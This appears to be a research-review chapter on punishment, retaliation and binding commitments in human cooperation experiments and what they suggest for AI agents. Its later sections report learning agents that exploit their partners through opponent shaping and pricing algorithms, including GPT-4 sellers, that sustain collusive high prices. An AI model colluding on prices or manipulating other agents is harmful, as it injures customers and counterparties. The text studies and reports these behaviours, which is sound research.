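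In every city some people punished members who had contributed at least as much as the punisher, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. The cities differed only slightly in how harshly people punished free-riders but greatly in how harshly they punished cooperators. The effect of punishment on contributions varied just as much, as these six cities show.

| Average contribution out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
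|---|---|---|
| **Boston** | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| **Copenhagen** | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| **Melbourne** | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| **Samara** | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| **Muscat** | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| **Athens** | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The option to punish raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, although the statistical evidence was weak in some of them. It made no significant difference in the other five. Across the cities, the rank correlation between antisocial punishment and contributions was −0.90.

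The reason is the same as for the condition (*p* − *e*)*F* > 1, where *e* is the chance of punishing a cooperator. A player in this game gains 0.6 by withholding a token and loses 3 for each deduction point received. Punishment therefore deters only if each token withheld brings more than 0.2 additional deduction points. Where cooperators receive as many deduction points as free-riders, withholding a token brings no additional points, so punishment does not deter it.

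Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. These correlations come from one group of students in each of 16 cities, so they can't establish what caused the difference. Revenge probably plays a part, because across the cities, the more people were punished in one round, the more they punished cooperators in the next. They didn't know who had punished them, but could guess that it was a high contributor.

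Nicklisch and Wolff (2011) let participants punish each other over many stages in each round. In the first stage, they found no evidence that people punished anyone more cooperative than themselves. They infer that in the usual one-stage game, free-riders who expect punishment punish the people likely to punish them, because they will have no chance to retaliate later.

Results also vary within a single society. Casari and Pancotto (2014) compared students with members of the general population who had the same geographical and cultural origins. Punishment increased cooperation among the students but not in the general population. Without punishment, students cooperated less than the others, but with it they cooperated more. This difference is a reason not to assume that punishment would have the same effect on AI agents.

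### Punishing the punishers

In Fehr and Gächter's design, people cannot retaliate directly against whoever punished them. Nikiforakis added a third stage in which people learned who had punished them and could pay to punish back. Contributions in six fixed groups of four averaged 3.5 tokens without punishment and 8.4 with punishment and retaliation. In three control groups where nobody could retaliate, the average with punishment was 14.8. The number of groups is small, but the trend over time points the same way. When people could retaliate, contributions fell from about 12 at the start to about 3 in the last round.

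In the fixed groups, people retaliated against 30% of punishments, and in two fifths of those cases the retaliation was harsher than the original punishment. The possibility of retaliation also discouraged punishment. People punished less often than in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, even though there was more free-riding to punish. Punishment was also less effective, with only 30% of those punished raising their contribution in the next round, compared with 89% in Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups. The published version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), reports that groups earned less than they did without punishment.

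This finding is worrying for AI agents because retaliation doesn't require anger. Nikiforakis notes that punishing a free-rider benefits the whole group, while retaliating does not. The retaliator benefits, because others may then leave them alone. A self-interested agent in a long relationship therefore has a reason to retaliate, much as the chain store has a reason to fight early entrants, but it may leave punishing free-riders to others. Agents without human emotions could therefore retaliate as destructively as people do, without the useful punishment of free-riders.

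People sometimes use a further stage of punishment constructively. *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* (Andrighetto et al., 2016) describes an experiment by Denant-Boemont and colleagues in which participants used this stage both to take revenge and to punish those who had failed to punish low contributors. A penal code requires punishing non-punishers in this way to prevent second-order free-riding. Overall, however, cooperation was lower than without the extra stage.

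Andrighetto and colleagues' own experiment gives a more hopeful result. Their 192 participants in Valencia kept the same identification numbers for 30 rounds, so everyone could trace who had done what. Participants could punish and retaliate in the middle ten rounds. Cooperation was no lower than in earlier experiments without retaliation, although comparing separate experiments gives weaker evidence than a comparison within one. Nikiforakis and Engelmann had earlier found that permanent identification numbers made people much less willing to punish, so it remains unclear whether traceability helps.

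Communication had a clearer effect. In some groups, a punisher could add a message stating how much members should contribute and why. In others, anyone who retaliated had to write to the target. Each arrangement raised contributions and earnings, but combining them produced no further gain. A punishment without an explanation may look like an attack, and AI agents can easily attach an explanation.

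Retaliation also calls the long-run gains into question. Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2015) ran an experiment with few restrictions on who could punish whom and when, and found no evidence that punishment raised earnings, even over 30 rounds. The gains in the 50-round experiment therefore seem to depend on a rule against direct retaliation as well as on time. Hiding the punisher's identity only partly prevents retaliation, since participants in the 16 cities took revenge on the people they suspected. Herrmann and colleagues consider this one reason why modern states reserve punishment for themselves.

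### Moving to the group with sanctions

In all the experiments above, the experimenter decided whether people could punish. But in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let participants choose each round between a group with sanctions and a group without. Most chose the group without sanctions at first. Over time nearly everybody moved to the group with sanctions and contributed heavily there, while cooperation in the other group collapsed.

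Free-riders had a reason to join the group with sanctions even if they disapproved of sanctions, because they profit only where others contribute and the contributors had moved there. AI agents, or the people who choose which platform their agents trade on, could have the same reason to move if they can compare results and are free to leave. But the group with sanctions became attractive only because some of its early members paid to punish free-riders. A platform of self-interested agents would have to punish free-riders itself before it had any advantage to offer.

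## Experiments in which people make binding promises or send costly signals

Punishing a free-rider always costs the punisher, whereas a promise to reward cooperation costs its maker only when the other player cooperates. If the promise is binding, its enforcement also doesn't depend on anyone's anger. In the experiments on binding promises, the laboratory's computer carried them out, so *q* was 1 by design. The open questions were whether people would promise large enough rewards and whether others would respond.

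### Paying the other player to cooperate

In 1994, the economist Hal Varian proposed a "compensation mechanism" that adds a stage before a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player offers to pay the other for cooperating. Both players see the offers and then choose their actions, and any payments due follow automatically. In the shared dilemma, any offer above 1 makes cooperation dominant for the player who receives it.

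Andreoni and Varian first tested the mechanism in 1999, in a game where adequate offers also made cooperation dominant. Cooperation rose from 26% to 50%, according to *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Charness, Fréchette and Qin, 2005), a working paper published in a journal in 2007.

Charness and colleagues tried three harder games. In these, cooperating with a defector costs a player more than it could gain by defecting against a cooperator, so an offer that removes the temptation to defect may not protect the other player from being the only one to cooperate. In one game, mutual cooperation paid 40 and 52, mutual defection paid 28 and 24, and a lone cooperator got 8. If the first player offers 12 and the second offers 16, the payoffs become:

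| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 44, 48 | 24, 44 |
| **First defects** | 40, 20 | 28, 24 |

Once the offers are in place, each player does best by matching the other, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. A longer argument rules out mutual defection in this game. If the second player expected mutual defection, they could offer slightly more than 20, which would make cooperation dominant for the first player and leave the second with more than 24. Charness and colleagues doubted that participants would reason that far.

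Their 144 students played 25 rounds with changing partners. The percentages of choices that were cooperative were as follows.

| | Without payments | With payments |
|---|---|---|
| **Game 1** | 15.8 | 53.9 |
| **Game 2** | 17.5 | 68.1 |
| **Game 3** | 10.8 | 42.9 |

Cooperation also added less to the players' joint earnings in Game 3 (20) than in the other two games (40 each).

About 68% of the pairs of offers made mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but people's cooperation also depended on the size of the offers. Cooperation was 10 to 25 percentage points higher when an offer only just cancelled the gain from defecting than when the offers were too small. It was another 18 to 38 points higher when both offers left a clear gain from cooperating. Charness and colleagues compare the bare minimum to offering somebody nothing in a bargaining experiment, since the other person can punish the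 stinginess at no cost. An agent that offered people only the smallest sufficient payment would therefore do badly, and it would be wiser to offer slightly more.

Even with binding payments, players still needed to trust each other. When the offers were consistent with a cooperative subgame-perfect equilibrium, both players cooperated only 54%, 60% and 29% of the time in the three games. The experimenters had selected students with high grades or with degrees in mathematics or science, so the participants were unusually well prepared.

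The design also protected participants from the manipulation that Jackson and Wilkie describe. They could pay only for the other player's cooperation, so nobody could commit to defecting by promising payments that would make their own cooperation unprofitable. AI agents that can write any contract would not have this protection. The mechanism also supports whatever the players regard as cooperation, including price-fixing, so Charness and colleagues warn that firms could use such payments to collude.

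### Promising to give if enough others do

In a larger group, a conditional promise has to specify how many others must join in. *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) describes a mechanism in which each person pledges to contribute if at least a certain number of people do. A computer finds the largest group of contributors that is consistent with every pledge and takes their contributions. Bastianello and Ismail's convention similarly picks the best outcome when several are consistent with the players' rules.

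*Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, an earlier working paper (Reischmann 2015), describes an experiment with groups of five. Each member had 10 points per round and could contribute all of them or none. Every contribution gave 6 points to each member, so contributing left a member 4 points worse off, but everyone ended with 30 if all five contributed and 10 if nobody did.

Suppose three members pledge to contribute if at least two others do, and the other two refuse. The three contribute and end with 18 each, while the refusers end with 28 each. Either refuser can then safely pledge to contribute if all four others do, because that pledge takes effect only when everyone contributes, which pays each member 30. If both refusers make this pledge, everyone contributes.

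The group can also end up with one free-rider. When four members each pledge to contribute only if three others do, they get 24 each and the fifth gets 34. None of the four wants to withdraw, because the other three pledges would then lapse and everybody would get 10. The theory therefore predicts that groups will end up with four or five contributors.

The 195 participants stayed in the same groups for 20 rounds. In the last ten rounds, members who could make conditional pledges contributed 93% of the time, compared with 60% in groups where people just chose whether to contribute. In a second version, each member had a one-in-five chance of getting nothing from the project and knew only whether they themselves would benefit. Among members who did benefit, the rates were 81% with pledges and 53% without. Contribution rates started out similar with and without pledges, but then declined in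 the groups without them.

Conditional pledges contain a threat as well as a promise, and in the second version that threat was sometimes carried out. Near the end, some people tried to free-ride in groups that had already settled, which released the others from their pledges and ended contributions altogether. Reischmann attributes some of these attempts to mistakes. People also reached the predicted outcomes without learning in the way the theory describes, since only about half of their pledges were both safe and at least as good a reply to the previous round as the pledge they replaced. This is mildly encouraging for agents that learn in other ways, although the groups had 20 rounds with the same partners to reach those outcomes.

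### Agreeing on one number

When people can give any amount and benefit unequally, they also have to decide who should give how much. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, compared three ways for groups of four to negotiate these contributions. They had climate treaties in mind but never mentioned climate to the participants.

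Under individual commitments, each participant promised their own amount, as countries do under the Paris Agreement. Under complex commitments, participants had to agree unanimously on a separate amount for each person. Under a uniform commitment, each participant proposed a minimum for everyone, and the lowest proposal applied to all. Participants could stay out of the negotiations, but more than 80% joined under every arrangement. The table shows average investment as a percentage of the level that would maximize the group's total earnings.

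| | Enforced | Not enforced |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual commitments** | 45 | 34 |
| **Complex commitments** | 48 | 34 |
| **Uniform commitment** | 83 | 52 |

The uniform rule works because it ties each person's contribution to everyone else's. The participants who benefited least got back 0.4 from each unit anyone invested in the common project, so promising another unit individually cost them 1 and returned only 0.4. But if all four took part and such a person had made the lowest proposal, raising it by 1 made everyone invest another unit, which returned 1.6 to that person. Raising the proposal was still profitable with three participants, when it returned 1.2, but not with two, when it returned 0.8.

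Complex commitments instead failed because only 43% of negotiations produced an agreement. When participants did reach one, they committed to 87% of the efficient level. In another experiment, where all four people had identical payoffs and equal contributions were an obvious solution, the complex and uniform arrangements did about equally well (58% and 57%). Agents with very different costs and benefits might therefore gain more from a simple standard than from a tailored deal. Even without enforcement, the uniform rule produced more investment than either alternative did with enforcement.

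The rule's weakness is that one reluctant participant lowers everyone's commitment. Schmidt and Ockenfels acknowledge that this would prevent any ambitious agreement among 192 countries and suggest starting with a smaller club.

Group size is a problem for other voluntary commitments too. In *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation* (Detemple and Kosfeld, 2025), members of a group could volunteer to commit their whole endowment to a common project. The commitments became binding only if the volunteers then voted for them unanimously. Groups of four often succeeded, but groups of eight or twelve almost never did.

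In a group of four, each member had 10 points and kept them if nobody contributed. If all four committed, each ended with 23 after paying a fee of 1. If only three did, they ended with 17 each, and the outsider with 28. The three would still gain from going ahead, and most people in that position voted to do so, but a minority rejected such an unequal result. The share who objected was no smaller in larger groups, so a unanimous vote became less likely. If one person in ten objected, for example, three volunteers would all agree 73% of the time, but eleven only 31%.

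*The Choice of Institutions to Solve Cooperation Problems* (Dannenberg and Gallier, 2020), a survey of such experiments, identifies the main barriers to adopting an institution as its cost, remaining opportunities to free-ride and a lack of chances to learn. Cooperation tends to be higher when people choose an institution themselves than when somebody imposes it. But many groups fail to adopt one and then often do badly, so the survey doesn't conclude that free choice is better overall.

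### Promises and threats that nobody enforces

People keep some of their unenforced promises in social dilemmas, even though self-interested players should ignore them. In Schmidt and Ockenfels's experiment, participants whose promises weren't enforced promised to invest 78% of the efficient level on average under the uniform rule and invested 52%. Under individual commitments, they promised 65% and invested 34%. Every group negotiated, so these figures don't show how much people would have invested without making promises.

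In *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Balliet (2010) combined 45 estimates from experiments and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation, a large effect. Face-to-face discussion raised it by 1.21 standard deviations, but written messages by only 0.46. The effect was stronger in larger groups, where binding agreements that need unanimity are hardest to reach.

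Face-to-face talk may work mainly because people are good at judging whom to trust. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) reports that it raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. The paper attributes roughly 74% of the increase to people recognizing how cooperative their partner was and acting accordingly, leaving only about a quarter for promises and reduced social distance. AI agents that exchange text are closer to people who communicate in writing, since their partners have no faces to study. A program can also produce a sincere-sounding message whatever it will go on to do.

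Talk can deter as well as reassure. Tingley and Walter (2011), in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, used the version of the chain-store game in which entrants don't know whether the defender prefers to fight. Before each entrant chose whether to enter, the defender could send that entrant a private message saying whether it would fight. Later entrants never saw the message, so bluffing could not damage the defender's reputation.

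In theory, such a message should have no effect, because every defender would send the same threat. In the experiment, almost all defenders did threaten to fight, yet the threats deterred entrants in the early rounds. Defenders who had made a threat also became more willing to carry it out. Making the threat therefore seems to have raised *q* slightly, even though the payoffs did not change. Tingley and Walter suggest that players' inexperience may explain part of the result, which would fit the effect appearing early. If such threats work only on inexperienced players, they are unlikely to deter an agent that has played thousands of games.

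Communication may be more useful alongside real penalties. Alsobay and colleagues varied 14 features of public goods experiments at once and found that punishment was most effective when people could also communicate consistently.

### Acts that show who can be trusted

Punishing someone can signal that the punisher is trustworthy. In *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) studied people who could pay to punish a stranger for treating someone else selfishly. Another participant saw what they did and then decided how much money to entrust to them. Participants entrusted more to punishers, who did return more. When people could instead show their good intentions by helping someone, they punished less and their punishment was a weaker signal.

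This gives even a self-interested player a reason to punish, since the trust it gains may repay the cost. But punishing signals trustworthiness only if trustworthy players lose less by it, on balance, than others do. Jordan and colleagues argue that the circumstances that make honesty profitable for some people also make it profitable for them to deter selfishness. Nothing guarantees this link in software, because a developer could write an agent that punishes every free-rider it sees and cheats whoever trusts it as a result.

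People don't always admire punishers. *Punishment in the public goods game is evaluated negatively* found that people judged them unfavorably. Its participants judged punishers in written scenarios and said whether they would cooperate with them, whereas Jordan and colleagues' participants had their own money at stake.

Spending money before a game begins is another possible signal. Casoria and Ciccone compared upfront investments chosen by players in a prisoner's dilemma with identical investments imposed by the experimenters. After low investments, people cooperated less if their partner had chosen the amount, apparently because they took the choice as a sign of unwillingness to cooperate. After high investments, it made no significant difference who had chosen the amount. This result gives little support to the idea that players can earn trust by choosing to invest more. One explanation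 is that a defector might also have found a high investment worth making.

### Playing against machines and through them

A machine can follow a rule of reciprocity more reliably than a person can, and people respond to the rule. In an early experiment, *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, 41 West German adolescents played three games of 100 rounds against a computer that copied their last move with a certain probability. The program had two versions, chosen so that a player trying to maximize earnings should respond differently to each. Participants received at most a hint about what the computer was doing, but their cooperation varied in the predicted direction, even when the same person faced both versions.

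Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, tested an algorithm that learns which of several simpler strategies to use, including some that propose a joint plan and punish any departure from it. It can also choose messages from a fixed list, such as proposals, threats and explanations of why it is punishing. When it could send these messages, people cooperated with it about as much as they did with each other. The messages were not binding, but the algorithm could back them up in later rounds, unlike the defender in Tingley and Walter's experiment, who met each entrant only once. The result therefore supports the use of threats that come with both an explanation and a credible response, but provides little evidence about single encounters.

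People can also commit themselves by letting a machine act for them. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human cooperation when acting through autonomous machines*, found that participants who programmed a self-driving car in advance chose more cooperatively in a social dilemma about driving than those who decided as drivers. The experimenters think this is because programming makes the immediate selfish reward less prominent.

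In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues studied groups that had to collect enough money over several rounds to avoid a probable loss. Groups succeeded more often when every member had delegated the whole game to an artificial agent beforehand. Delegation prevented people from giving in to temptation partway through or retaliating when others seemed to contribute too little. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents, and participants wrongly expected the agents to contribute less than people.

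This kind of delegation is a commitment against one's own later impulses. It differs from the commitments that solve a prisoner's dilemma, which the other player must be able to see and gain by responding to. Defection also isn't dominant when a group has a target, because members have a selfish reason to contribute whenever their money might decide whether the group reaches it. An agent that never feels tempted or betrayed would gain little from delegating in this way.

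Delegating decisions to an AI may also make other people less cooperative. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 3,552 people played several two-player games, including ones that measured trust and cooperation. Participants trusted and cooperated less when they knew that ChatGPT was deciding for their partner. Their behavior did not worsen when they were unsure whether a person or the model was deciding. Many participants still delegated their own decisions to the model, especially when their partner would not be told.

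## Retaliation learned by algorithms

People often punish defectors out of anger, even at a loss to themselves. A learning algorithm feels no anger, but it could learn to retaliate if doing so raised its reward. Several lines of research test whether algorithms learn to retaliate without a programmer building it in.

### Why independent learners defect

An independent learner adjusts its behavior to raise its own reward and treats the other agents as a fixed part of its environment. When two such learners repeatedly play the shared dilemma with no memory of earlier rounds, each can always raise its payoff slightly by cooperating slightly less often, because defection is dominant. Every adjustment therefore moves them towards defection, and both end up with a payoff of 1.

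If the players remember the previous round, cooperating can be the better choice, but only if the partner responds to it strongly enough. The limit on random forgiveness implies that, with δ at 0.8, the partner must be at least 62.5 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. Strategies that start out random seldom respond that strongly, so both learners drift towards defection. Once they defect nearly all the time, there is little reciprocity left for either to discover. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) found that independent learners usually ended in mutual defection even when the game repeated indefinitely.

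Language models seem to learn greedy play even though they start from human writing instead of random strategies. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) trained several open-source models with standard reinforcement learning, in which a model repeats whatever has earned it more reward. The models played two games about dividing items and a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with its actions relabelled A and B so that they would not recognize it. They began with cooperative tendencies, but their rewards settled at the level of greedy play in all three games. The trained models could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that cooperated too readily when set to a low reasoning effort.

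### Learning that the partner learns

Foerster and colleagues' remedy, LOLA, was an early example of opponent shaping, in which an agent accounts for how its own behavior affects what its partner learns. A LOLA agent adjusts its strategy to do better against the strategy its partner will have after the partner's next learning step, whereas an independent learner responds only to the partner's current strategy.

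A LOLA agent takes into account how its policy affects its partner's next learning step. This would change nothing in a dilemma without memory, where defection stays dominant for the partner. In the repeated game, an agent that answers defection with defection makes cooperation more profitable for its partner. The partner then learns to cooperate more, which benefits the agent, so training pushes the agent to reciprocate more. Pairs of LOLA agents learned to play something close to tit-for-tat.

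The original method needed to know or estimate the partner's internal settings and assumed a particular learning rule. According to Piche and colleagues, the computation it requires also grows with the square of the number of those settings, which rules it out for large language models. They instead used Advantage Alignment, which requires less computation. This method reinforces actions that help the partner when an agent has recently done better than expected, and actions that hurt the partner when the agent has done worse. Across the three games, models trained this way earned more together than models with standard training, and a greedy learner that trained against one of them could not exploit it. However, these models did not discover retaliation for themselves, because the developer wrote reciprocity into the training rule. The method also needs both agents' rewards during training,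 which competing firms might not share.

An agent can use the same ability to exploit its partner. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, paired two copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. When the copies learned independently, both ended up defecting. The researchers then had one copy update only after its partner had updated several times, so that its training reflected how its play had changed the partner's learning. This "shaper" steered its partner into exploitable play in the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken. In games where both could gain from coordinating, it steered the pair towards better joint results.

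*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can learn to cooperate with each other without any special learning rule if they train against varied enough partners. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple strategies drawn at random. The agents were not told which kind of partner they faced, so they had to work it out from the partner's moves and adapt during the game.

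Weis and colleagues traced the cause by training agents in stages. An agent trained only against the random strategies learned to adapt quickly to its opponent. A new agent trained against that one learned to extort it, as Press and Dyson's analysis predicts for an opponent that adapts. When two extorters trained against each other, each gradually pushed the other into cooperating more.

The agents fell back into mutual defection if they trained only with each other, or if they learned at the start of each game whom they were facing. The second result is surprising because, in the theory of readable programs, more information about a partner makes cooperation easier. Here, knowing the partner's identity only removed the need to adapt during the game, and with it the partner's means of applying pressure. The agents were small networks playing exactly 100 rounds, which Weis and colleagues treat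 as a good approximation to an endless game for such networks, but a more capable agent might learn to defect near the end.

### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

The most detailed evidence on learned retaliation comes from simulated markets. Two sellers of similar products face something like a prisoner's dilemma, because they both profit if they both charge high prices, but each can gain by undercutting the other. Cooperation between them harms their customers, so economists call it collusion and regulators try to prevent it.

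Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two pricing algorithms compete in such a market. In each period, both chose one of 15 prices based only on the two prices from the previous period. The algorithms used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each of the 15 prices, given each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices. The algorithm usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random, less often as time passes. It then updates the estimate for the price it just charged. Nobody told the algorithms to collude, and they could not communicate.

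With the settings that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, the algorithms captured on average 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have earned. That share fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Monopoly prices in this market are about 31% above competitive ones, which raises each seller's profit by about half and cuts sales by more than a fifth.

Algorithms might charge high prices only because they haven't learned that undercutting is profitable, so high prices alone don't show deterrence. To test for deterrence, Calvano and colleagues waited until both strategies had stopped changing, then forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other responded by cutting its own price, and prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the algorithm forced to cut its price ended up worse off.

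When Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price in pairs that had settled on 1.78, the other dropped to about 1.54, whether the cut was large or small. After a small cut, both algorithms went below the price that the first had been forced to charge. Calvano and colleagues argue that a punishment would overshoot like this, but a system drifting back to its resting point would not. Prices also stayed close to the competitive level when the algorithms had no memory and so could not punish, or when they gave little weight to future profits, so that punishment would do little to deter them.

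This looks much like the stick followed by a carrot in Abreu's penal codes. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) treats the learned strategies as an implicit penal code and proposes to stop collusion by detecting and dismantling the punishments. But Calvano and colleagues found that the two strategies almost never formed a subgame-perfect equilibrium. About half of the pairs were in Nash equilibrium, so the threats were often enough to keep prices up, but carrying them out was seldom the best response in every situation that could arise.

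### Whether the retaliation deters anything

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of the same kind of algorithm. They reproduced both the high prices and the retaliation, then switched off learning and tested the retaliation's effects.

They first forced one algorithm to *raise* its price. In 960 pairs, its partner responded by cutting its own price, as if the increase had been an attack. Epivent and Lambin had reported the same effect earlier. In nine pairs out of ten, prices also returned to the same resting point from every starting position, so they would have recovered after any disturbance. Even pairs of randomly filled tables returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, though they took nearly three times as long.

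These results weaken the case that the algorithms learned to punish, but they don't refute it. A penal code may also respond to every departure from the agreed path, and a good one brings both players back to cooperation. Calvano and colleagues had reported that most of their pairs returned to cooperation from every starting position, and they saw this as a sign that the cooperation was robust.

The algorithms could have gained by deviating for longer, which is harder to reconcile with deterrence. A single price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, much as Calvano and colleagues had found, but that test makes the deviating algorithm return to its old strategy immediately. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best plan against each partner's fixed strategy, allowing for the partner's reactions and for further deviations. This plan raised profits by 17.5% on average, and at least one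 algorithm could gain in all but one of the 1,024 pairs. The retaliation was therefore enough to deter a single price cut but not a well-planned deviation, and prices stayed high because neither algorithm ever tried the better plan.

Calvano and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that even a smart opponent could gain very little. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation checked only one-step improvements from the usual prices. Training also matters, since the average gain fell to 10.4% when they retrained five pairs under Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule. Five pairs are too few to establish how large the gap usually is.

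The algorithms also failed to respond to a real threat. When they started out cooperating with a partner programmed to play grim trigger, 77% undercut that partner within four periods and never regained cooperation. And when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched algorithms trained with different partners, the price increase above the competitive level shrank by 80%, even if both algorithms had previously settled on the same price. Calvano and colleagues had earlier found that profits collapsed in a similar way, then recovered once the algorithms were allowed to learn again. An agent trained like this would not usefully deter a stranger from defecting when they first met.

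Incomplete learning could explain high prices that are not sustained by the threat of retaliation. Q-learning updates only the estimate for the price just charged. As random trials become rarer, the estimates for other prices are based on a few old trials, so the algorithm can undervalue a profitable price cut and never try it again. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite Asker and colleagues, who found that shortsighted learners priced competitively once they also worked out what other prices would have earned. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) calls high prices "spurious" collusion when the learners have no memory and so cannot retaliate.

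Whether more advanced algorithms learn to retaliate is still disputed. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, studied algorithms that choose from a continuous range of prices and reported reward and punishment that discourage deviations. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested only algorithms that use tables, and they left open whether neural networks learn genuine retaliation. Tables can hold working punishment rules, since the two researchers wrote some by hand.

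### High prices without any threat

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that prices can end up far above the competitive level even when both sellers competently pursue their own profit and neither uses an algorithm that punishes competitors. A ban on such algorithms would therefore not guarantee competitive prices.

In a simple case, two sellers with no production costs compete for a buyer who will pay up to 1 and buys from the cheaper seller. One seller ignores its competitor and draws its price at random. Its chance of charging more than *p* is 0.37/*p* for any *p* from 0.37 up to 1, so in 37% of rounds it charges exactly 1. The other seller uses an algorithm to learn which price earns the most. Every price between 0.37 and 1 earns it the same 0.37 on average, so a tiny adjustment by the random seller is enough to make a price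 just below 1 the best choice. The learner then makes 37% of the sales at almost 1, and the random seller makes the rest at lower prices. Each earns about 0.37 per round on average, so the buyer pays about 0.74, although ordinary competition would have driven the price close to zero.

Neither seller has an incentive to change its strategy. The learner already charges its best price and cannot influence the random seller, which ignores it. If the random seller undercut more often, the learner would lower its price too. That prospect keeps prices high much as a threat would, but the learner is only adapting to the market, and lowering its price in response costs it nothing.

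Whether this counts as collusion depends partly on the definition. In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, the computer scientist Jason Hartline objects that collusion requires two parties, so each must have some way to avoid it. He would allow only algorithms with no swap regret, meaning that in hindsight they could not have gained by consistently replacing one of their prices with another. When both sellers use such algorithms, prices become competitive. In the example, only the learner has to meet this standard.

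These markets show that good joint results are weak evidence of deterrence among AI agents. Agents may cooperate because defecting brings retaliation, because they haven't found a better strategy, or because one of them adapts in a way that happens to sustain cooperation. Only retaliation gives any protection against a more capable new agent.

### Sellers that write about price wars

A seller based on a language model can consider retaliation before experiencing it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used, for 300 periods. They prompted each agent to maximize long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation or retaliation. The agents could see recent prices and wrote plans for themselves to read in the next period.

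Prices rose above the competitive level without the hundreds of thousands of periods that Q-learning needs. They rose further when the prompt stressed profitability than when it mentioned that lower prices usually sell more. The agents tended to follow each other's price cuts and increases, and this response faded over several periods.

Of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. Fish and colleagues tested whether such sentences affected prices by rewinding the simulation to an earlier period, replacing an agent's notes with a warning about price wars and letting the agent choose again. Over 3,024 trials, this raised prices by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Deleting the old notes might have had an effect by itself, but inserting sentences about undercutting lowered prices, so the content evidently mattered.

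The effect is small, and explicit worries about price wars were rare. Still, this is closer to deterrence in Schelling's sense than anything in the Q-learning experiments, because an expectation of retaliation changed what the agents did. The agents probably learned that expectation from human writing. Fish and colleagues also found high prices with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

### Punishment by formula

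The pricing algorithms could retaliate only by lowering their own prices. Other researchers give learning agents a separate option to give up some of their own reward to punish another agent, but standard learners seldom use it well. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, added a punishment option to several existing methods, including LOLA. In the Coin Game, where an agent that takes a coin of its partner's color gains 1 point and the partner loses 2, most of these agents never learned to punish effectively. One method that failed was trained to maximize the group's reward, so second-order free-riding cannot be the whole explanation, and learning when to punish also seems difficult in itself.

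In Tang and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation, agents have less to learn. Each agent first trains a detector to predict which of another agent's actions would hurt it most. A fixed formula then sets the punishment, which is harsher for more harmful actions. The formula also lowers the chance of punishing an agent whose defections have not declined after earlier punishments.

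In a public goods game with five players and a factor of 3, a free-rider gains 0.4 by keeping a unit. If all four others punish, a fine above 0.1 from each should be enough to deter this. In the simulations, everyone cooperated when the fine was at least 0.3, even if punishers lost as much as 1.4 by punishing. A fine of 0.2 worked only when punishers lost little.

The method also did better than the alternatives in four games where agents move around a map. The table gives the group's total reward, before deductions for punishment, for the full method and two weakened versions.

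| | Coin Game | Snow clearing | Stag hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full method** | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439.3 |
| **Untrained detector** | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 |
| **Always punishes defection** | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 438.8 |

Nearly all the benefit depends on detecting defection correctly. Reducing the chance of punishment made almost no difference among agents that responded to punishment, because they soon stopped defecting. It helped against a partner programmed to defect forever, where it avoided losses from pointless punishment.

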